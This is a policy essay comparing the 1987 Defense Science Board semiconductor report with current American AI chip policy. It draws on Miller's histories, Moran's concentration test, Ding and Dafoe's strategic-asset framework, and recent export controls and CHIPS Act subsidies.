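The argument that AI requires leading-edge chips is also weaker than it looks. NSCAI's draft said that many national security uses of AI would need only modest resources, and that the hardware was mostly available off the shelf. This weakens the case for subsidising the newest factories to support military AI in general, but not the case for subsidising them to support the largest AI systems. The 1987 task force had a similar difficulty, since most weapons then in service used chips designed years earlier.

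### Who cites the 1987 report

NSCAI's published chapter on microelectronics makes an argument similar to the 1987 report's, but none of its 21 endnotes cites the report. The similarity is poor evidence of influence, because two groups that begin with American military superiority and end with foreign chip factories could easily arrive at similar reasoning independently.

Historians of SEMATECH do cite the 1987 report. Flamm and Wang used it to explain why the Pentagon paid half of the consortium's costs. Later policy studies can draw on newer Defense Science Board work. For instance, the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) cites the board's 2022 report in a note, alongside studies from the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association.

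The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a policy group founded by NSCAI's chairman, Eric Schmidt, made a similar case two years after the commission. SCSP's *National Action Plan for U.S. Advantage in Advanced Compute and Microelectronics* (2023) said that advances in computing hardware had supported a decade of rapid progress in AI and warned that American leadership was not assured. It also warned that chipmakers were approaching physical limits, so computing power might not keep doubling every two years, a concern the 1987 task force did not have. SCSP described the United States as the leader in chip innovation for nearly the industry's whole history, which fits what happened in the 1990s better than the 1987 forecast does.

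### Decline and recovery in "Chip War"

Miller, who teaches at Tufts University's Fletcher School, tells the story of the 1980s in the third part of *Chip War* (2022), "Leadership Lost?". SuperSummary's guide places the Pentagon's alarm in chapter 18, "The Crude Oil of the 1980s". The chapter takes its title from Jerry Sanders, the head of the chipmaker AMD, who compared chips to oil. In it, Noyce, Sanders and other executives look to Washington for help, while the Pentagon decides that military superiority requires leadership in electronics and that Japan's rise threatens both. The 1987 report's argument starts with essentially the same steps.

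The next chapter covers SEMATECH and takes its title, "Death Spiral", from a phrase of Noyce's. According to SuperSummary, Miller gives the consortium some credit for helping American companies work together but focuses on its struggle to save the lithography industry, and ends the chapter with Noyce's death in 1990. After one more chapter on Japan, the book begins a part called "America Resurgent". The official alarm therefore comes near the low point of a story about recovery, and private companies are the main actors in the rest of it.

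Miller thinks the military problem remains. He told Tufts Now (2022) that American forces now rely in many cases on Taiwan and South Korea to produce their chips, and that the Pentagon accepts this because it has no other option. If Miller is right, much of the dependence that the 1987 task force predicted did come about, but decades later than expected, with different suppliers, and after American companies had regained their lead in design.

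### Business models and government aid

Miller draws the policy lesson more directly in *Rewire*, arguing that companies' ability to find a workable business model did more for the American recovery than any government aid. Intel bet on microprocessors and won the contract to supply the first IBM personal computer. Micron survived in memory chips by making them more cheaply than its Japanese competitors. Miller describes American industrial policy in the same period as "reactive, defensive, and largely ineffective".

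Miller supports his doubts about government judgement with an example from the beginning of the industry. In 1959 the US military commissioned a study of how electronics might become smaller. The researchers visited 15 companies and laboratories, including Texas Instruments and Fairchild, which were then making the first integrated circuits. According to Miller, the researchers reported no sign that either company was about to create a new industry.

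But the same history shows how much the industry depended on government customers. By Miller's own figures, defence and space programmes bought nearly every integrated circuit produced in 1962 and still bought 40 percent in 1968. American Affairs adds that the Air Force largely paid for Texas Instruments' first leading-edge factory in 1961. Miller calls the government's role supportive, which seems too weak for those years. Officials paid for the winning invention's early production when hardly anyone else would, although they did not choose it. Miller accepts that the technology might have developed more slowly without them.

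Taiwan and Singapore provide a better test of his argument. In 1987, when the foundry business was new, each government helped set up a foundry. Taiwan's, TSMC, became one of the largest companies in Asia. Singapore's, Chartered Semiconductor, lost money for years, and its owners sold it in 2009. Miller concludes that Singapore's officials chose the right industry at the right time but failed to foresee that the leading company would take most of the profit. Similar support produced very different results, which is good evidence that public money was not enough, but it doesn't show that the money was unimportant. The Taiwanese government supplied much of TSMC's starting capital, pressed local businessmen to invest and gave the company tax breaks.

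Miller judges SEMATECH partly by a standard Noyce set, the survival of American lithography companies, and by that standard it failed. His evidence on other equipment is mixed. People who developed an inspection machine at the California company KLA disagree about whether SEMATECH's support mattered, and former Applied Materials executives say SEMATECH made little difference to their business. Miller considers the technology roadmaps SEMATECH's greatest success.

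He also says that SEMATECH spent about half its budget on lithography in the late 1980s. This is hard to reconcile with Irwin and Klenow's finding that SEMATECH spent less than $30 million on all its projects with equipment makers in 1989, unless he is counting machines it bought for its own production lines. If the share was smaller, the fate of the lithography companies is a less complete measure of SEMATECH's work.

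Miller does think some public research succeeded. In 1976 DARPA asked three academics to identify obstacles to making smaller chips. They found six, judged that industry could easily overcome two, and recommended spending $500,000 a year on the other four. One of these was designing chips with millions of components, which nobody could do by hand. The research that followed helped to create the chip-design software industry, which three American companies now dominate. Foreign chipmakers need this software and can hardly get it elsewhere, so Washington can use it as a choke point to enforce export controls.

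He concludes from cases like this that governments should pay for research, prototypes and training, and should protect choke points. He calls bringing the whole chip industry home "a fantasy". The university centres that the 1987 task force proposed fit this advice well. The manufacturing institute fits only in part, because it would have developed new methods but also done work that chipmakers had strong commercial reasons to do themselves.

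### What Miller's critics dispute

Flamm thinks *Chip War* neglects both trade policy and SEMATECH. Miller stops in 1990, so he covers only three years of a consortium that lasted more than twenty and misses its part in an industry-wide effort that cut the time between generations of manufacturing equipment from three years to two. Economic studies show that innovation sped up after 1994, while chip prices fell at unprecedented rates and the American share of the world market passed Japan's. Flamm also finds it implausible to credit Micron with the recovery, because most of American chip companies' sales growth in the 1990s came from microprocessors and other non-memory products.

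The point about Micron is a convincing criticism of the book, but a less convincing one of *Rewire*, where Miller gives Intel's microprocessors a central place and praises the roadmaps. Flamm's case for SEMATECH is harder to settle. The timing fits his account, but competition between Intel and its rivals or growing demand for personal computers could also have contributed to faster innovation after 1994. *Issues in Science and Technology* took a middle position, concluding that SEMATECH achieved what its founding companies wanted but was only a partial answer to keeping American leadership.

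Flamm also finds Miller inconsistent on export controls. Miller argues that others have exaggerated how far Western controls held back the Soviet Union, yet he describes controls on China as potentially devastating, and Flamm asks what changed. Flamm's own review contains part of an answer. As equipment and materials became separate industries, a country had to import more things to copy the newest chips, so the countries that sold them had more to withhold. But declassified CIA reports estimated that, despite Western controls, the Soviet Union still obtained enough foreign equipment and materials for its military needs, at a very high price, while its civilian industry suffered most from shortages and poor quality.

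## How well the 1987 case fits AI chip policy now

Compute security policy has three aims: to assure a country's supply of AI chips, to deny them to rivals, and to protect the hardware from theft and tampering. The 1987 task force wrote almost entirely about supply. Finding 2.7, on Soviet access to technology that had moved abroad, came close to addressing denial, but it concerned where production happened rather than who could buy the chips. None of the report's eleven findings dealt with tampering, which the Defense Science Board took up in 2005.

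### American measures and their 1987 counterparts

Washington changed its chip rules several times in 2025 and early 2026, so the table dates each measure.

| Aim | American measure | Nearest counterpart in the 1987 report |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | $39 billion for chip factories, mostly as grants (August 2022) | None; companies would build their own |
| Supply | Tax credit for factories, 25 percent in 2022 and 35 percent under a law of July 2025 | None |
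| Supply | National research centre, which lost its operator's funding in August 2025 | The manufacturing institute |
| Supply | Stake of about 10 percent in Intel (August 2025) | None |
| Supply | 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips (January 2026) | None; members disagreed over "Buy American" |
| Denial | Controls on sales of AI chips and manufacturing equipment to China (from October 2022) | Finding 2.7 named a similar danger but had no remedy |
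| Denial and protection | Proposed location checks on exported AI chips (May 2025) | None |

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided subsidies for chip factories and another $11 billion for research. Part of the research money was for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, where chipmakers, equipment companies and universities would share laboratories and prototype lines. The centre was the measure that most closely resembled the institute the task force had called its most crucial recommendation. In August 2025 the Commerce Department cancelled an agreement worth up to $7.4 billion with Natcast, the non-profit that ran the centre, arguing that the previous administration had set Natcast up unlawfully. The government continued to subsidise factories, which the task force had never proposed.

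The Intel stake also went well beyond the 1987 proposals. The Defense Science Board task force had suggested a government-backed loan as one way to start its institute, but not public ownership of a chipmaker. The government paid for the stake with $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had not yet received and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. That programme does have a precedent in the task force's optional production line for defence.

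Arizona is the main test of the factory subsidies. TSMC, which received a $6.6 billion grant, began volume production there in late 2024 with a four-nanometre process, and Nvidia presented its first AI processor wafer from the plant in October 2025. The plant's chips were advanced but not leading-edge, because TSMC was already using a newer process in Taiwan and started on a still newer one before the end of 2025. The AI wafers made in Arizona also still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Intel began production with its newest process in Arizona in late 2025, at first mainly for its own processors.

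TSMC could not have joined the 1987 institute, which was open only to firms with beneficial ownership in the United States. That rule made sense when the worry was that foreign companies would gain at the expense of American ones. If the worry is a war over Taiwan, a foreign company's factory in Arizona is useful, though less so if it depends on engineers, materials and packaging from Taiwan.

American policy on denying chips to China has been less steady. The Commerce Department began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and manufacturing equipment to China in October 2022, and added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI processor, in December 2024. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 processor to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. The January 2026 tariff covered such chips as they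 passed through the United States but exempted those for American data centres, so it did more to collect the government's share than to bring production back to the United States.

Location checks are meant to reveal whether a buyer has moved chips to a forbidden country. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require them on exported AI chips, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software to do this. The checks work only if the owner cannot disable them or falsify their results, so using them to enforce export restrictions depends on protecting the hardware.

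### Comparing the two periods

A cutoff of AI chips from Taiwan would probably be more sudden than anything the 1987 task force expected from Japan, but its effects would be slower than those of an ammunition shortage. The experts GAO consulted for *Industrial Base* (1994), its assessment of the Pentagon's foreign suppliers, worried most in the short term about supplies used up in combat, such as missiles, fuel and spare parts. AI processors last for years, so existing data centres would keep running during a blockade, but they couldn't expand or replace failed chips. The longer the blockade lasted, the closer it would come to what the task force feared, that Americans would have to work with older chips than their rivals. GAO also noted that delays do more military harm when a technology is changing quickly, so even a temporary interruption should be taken seriously.

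Foundries such as TSMC have no computer business to favour, unlike the integrated Japanese companies of the 1980s. This removes one of the task force's worries but makes its main remedy less useful. The institute was to develop methods for its members' factories, but Nvidia and AMD have no factories. A copy of SEMATECH could help Intel and Micron directly, but it could help the designers of most American AI processors only if Intel, Micron or other manufacturers in the United States made chips for them.

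As in 1987, military orders are too small to sustain a chip industry. But American chipmakers in 1986 were losing money and cutting research, whereas AI companies in 2026 want more chips than manufacturers can supply. The case for subsidy is therefore narrower. Private buyers will pay for more factories, but an individual buyer has little reason to pay extra for one in a safer place if most of the benefit goes to the country as a whole.

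DRAM has also become a bottleneck again, though not in the way the task force expected. In a forecast reported by Android Authority on 3 December 2026, the market researcher IDC said supply agreements and committed AI orders were taking about half of available memory capacity. It expected the average smartphone price to rise about 29 percent in 2026, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall about 14 percent. The task force valued DRAMs mainly for the manufacturing skill that companies gained by making them, but the problem now is a shortage of the memory itself. The United States has only one large producer, which makes it harder to respond, but having more would not necessarily have prevented a worldwide shortage.

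### Moran's concentration test

In 1990, Georgetown University professor Theodore Moran proposed a way to identify dangerous foreign dependence without relying on companies' own claims. Under his "4/4/50" rule, a market is vulnerable if four or fewer foreign countries or companies supply more than half of it. He reasoned that a small group of suppliers could agree to withhold a product, which a large group would find difficult. According to GAO, he thought foreign dependence was a matter for public policy only when supply was concentrated.

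The DRAM market of 1986 easily met the country half of the rule, and meeting either half is enough. Estimates of the American merchant share range from under 5 percent to under 25 percent, so foreign producers had at least three-quarters of the market, and most of their production was in Japan. The market probably met the company half too, but this is harder to check because the 1987 task force gave no DRAM shares by firm. If foreign companies had 95 percent of the market, the largest four would have less than half only if there were at least eight foreign companies of nearly equal size. Even with seven equal companies, the largest four would have 54 percent.

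| Market | Four or fewer foreign countries above half? | Four or fewer foreign companies above half? |
|---|---|---|
| DRAMs, 1986 | Yes, mainly Japan | Probably |
| Leading-edge processors, early 2020s | Yes, almost all from Taiwan | Yes, almost all from TSMC |
| DRAMs, late 2025 | Yes, about two-thirds from South Korean companies | Yes, Samsung and SK Hynix |

The processor figure is Chris Miller's 2022 estimate. New production in Arizona reduces Taiwan's share, but the chips TSMC makes there still count towards a foreign company's share. Even if TSMC moved all its production to the United States, the market would still fail Moran's company test. Micron, which had about a quarter of DRAM sales in late 2025, is the opposite case, an American company that makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. Market share therefore needs to be counted separately by company ownership and by production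 location.

Moran's test also gives the same answer for Japan in 1986, Taiwan now and South Korea now, although the dangers differ greatly. Moran did not distinguish between politically reliable and unreliable suppliers. GAO listed other risk factors that would separate the three cases, including shipping routes, natural disasters, the supplier's political stability and whether the United States could rebuild a lost industry. It also described a more sensitive measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. Four companies with 12.75 percent each, just over half the market together, contribute about 650 points, while a single company with 90 percent contributes 8,100. Moran's test flags both markets, but the index shows that the second leaves much less room to find another supplier.

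Some experts raised a more basic objection, telling GAO that military requirements are often so specific that almost every product has only a few possible suppliers, in which case the test would exclude very little. This objection has less force for AI processors and memory, which have large commercial markets. For these products, the test is useful for establishing that a dependence exists but much less useful for deciding how much to spend on reducing it.

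Moran's remedies differ from the 1987 report's. He wanted to give public money first to projects with a high military payoff and little commercial appeal, and last to those with strong commercial prospects. The task force's institute would have ranked low, and so would most CHIPS Act factories. He would have let companies from allied countries join the projects he supported if they did the research in the United States and produced there or in a neutral third country. TSMC's Arizona plant partly fits this model, but the company develops its newest processes in Taiwan.

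### What makes a chip strategic

Concentration is only one reason for a government to intervene. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2020) proposed that an asset's strategic level is the product of three factors: its importance, the size of its externalities (costs or benefits that fall on people other than those making the decision), and how far those externalities favour one country over its rivals. An asset that scores zero on any factor is therefore not strategic. Machine guns, for example, are important to an army, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so they need no special attention from national leaders.

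Ding and Dafoe described three kinds of externality. Cumulative advantages occur when experience and scale make it hard for newcomers to enter. Infrastructure advantages occur when a technology improves many other industries, as railways did. Dependency occurs when a few suppliers could cut off something essential. Chips have all three, which helps to explain why arguments about them become confused. The 1987 task force began with dependency, then argued for DRAMs mostly on the basis of cumulative advantage.

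Under the framework, the case for subsidy also depends on whether companies have a reason to invest too little in chips, not just on whether weapons need them. Ding and Dafoe noted that scholars disagree about this, and cited a study that found semiconductor firms capture most of the benefit from their own research. Where that is true, the case for subsidizing research is weaker, but the danger of a cutoff remains.

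They tested their ideas on the technological rivalry between the United States and Japan, and thought American officials had often considered a technology's importance without considering whether it needed government help. In 1986 the US government treated the whole machine tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports, although many machine tools were standard products with suppliers in several countries. The limits held back new producers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that could have reduced dependence on Japan. Meanwhile, the Pentagon overlooked its dependence on an American company, Avtex, the only producer of a rayon fibre essential to missiles and rockets. Officials discovered this when Avtex announced in 1988 that it would close.

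Ding and Dafoe were less critical of chip policy. They considered support for microelectronics well founded because progress in chips helped the whole computer industry. They objected more to the Pentagon's handling of software, which it knew was important but never organised properly. Its weapons used some 400 programming languages and variants. The budget of the office responsible for introducing a common language peaked at $7 million, while the 1987 task force wanted $200 million a year for its manufacturing institute. Ding and Dafoe did not claim that better choices would have changed the outcome of the rivalry, since Japan's economic troubles in the 1990s removed some of the dangers anyway.

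Ding and Dafoe's framework reveals a conflict in current policy. Controls on manufacturing equipment use China's dependence on foreign suppliers, but they also reduce those suppliers' sales. American companies had about half of the world equipment market when Ding and Dafoe wrote, and cumulative advantage depends on revenue. If European and Japanese companies take the lost business, the controls weaken an industry that the United States wants to keep strong. Joint controls reduce this problem, and the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023. But joint controls also encourage China to build its own equipment industry.

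### Making chips or using them

Ding went further in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), arguing that countries gain lasting economic power by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries, rather than by dominating the sector that produces it. The US rivalry with Japan is one of his main cases. Japanese companies took the lead in consumer electronics and important kinds of chip, but Japan did not overtake the United States as an economic power. In his view, the United States did better at spreading computers through its economy, partly because its universities trained far more people who could put them to use.

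On this reading, the 1987 task force focused too much on factories. Its proposal for eight university centres fits Ding's advice better than the institute does, although the centres would have trained people to make chips and Ding is more concerned with people who can use them. For AI, his argument favours spending on training, software and adoption over competing at every stage of chip production.

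Supporters of supply security can reasonably reply that American companies in the 1980s and 1990s could fill offices with computers because Asian producers kept selling them memory. The case is therefore weak evidence about what happens to a country that loses its supply. The forecast fall in phone and PC sales in 2026 suggests that even without a war, a shortage can slow the spread of a technology. The United States also kept the lead in microprocessors, so it succeeded in using computers without giving up the sector that made them.

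The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different dangers. Ding's evidence gives strong reason not to expect a country to decline merely because another makes more chips, but little reason to accept a supply that a blockade could stop. A government that accepts both points would pay for enough secure production to keep its data centres and industries running, without trying to lead in every kind of chip.

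### How much depends on chips

All these arguments assume that compute largely determines what AI systems can do. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in models' capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the amount. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

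The two statements are compatible because researchers need chips to find better algorithms. They try many ideas in smaller training runs before using the best ones in a large model, so a company with more chips can test more ideas. It also needs chips to serve its customers. Counting only the final training run therefore understates how much compute a leading AI company needs.

Published data do not yet show how much AI progress comes from chips and how much from algorithms. OpenAI has released figures for 13 models on log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that this error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. More chips, better algorithms or both could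 have caused the change.

Algorithmic progress matters most for policies that deny chips to a rival. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's chips and algorithmic efficiency improves fivefold a year. A tenfold gain in efficiency would take about 17 months, so a rival that learned the same methods could match the leader's present capability in that time without adding chips. The leader would have advanced by then, and could still run far more copies of its models, but its lead in chips would not guarantee a fixed lead in capability. In 1987 the Soviet Union was about five years behind in memory chips, and its weapons designers could not make up the difference by copying a better method.

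If a country's chip supply is cut off, efficient algorithms allow it to do more with the chips it already has. It would still need new ones, because cheaper AI gives people reasons to use more of it, and competitors with uninterrupted supplies would benefit from the same algorithms.
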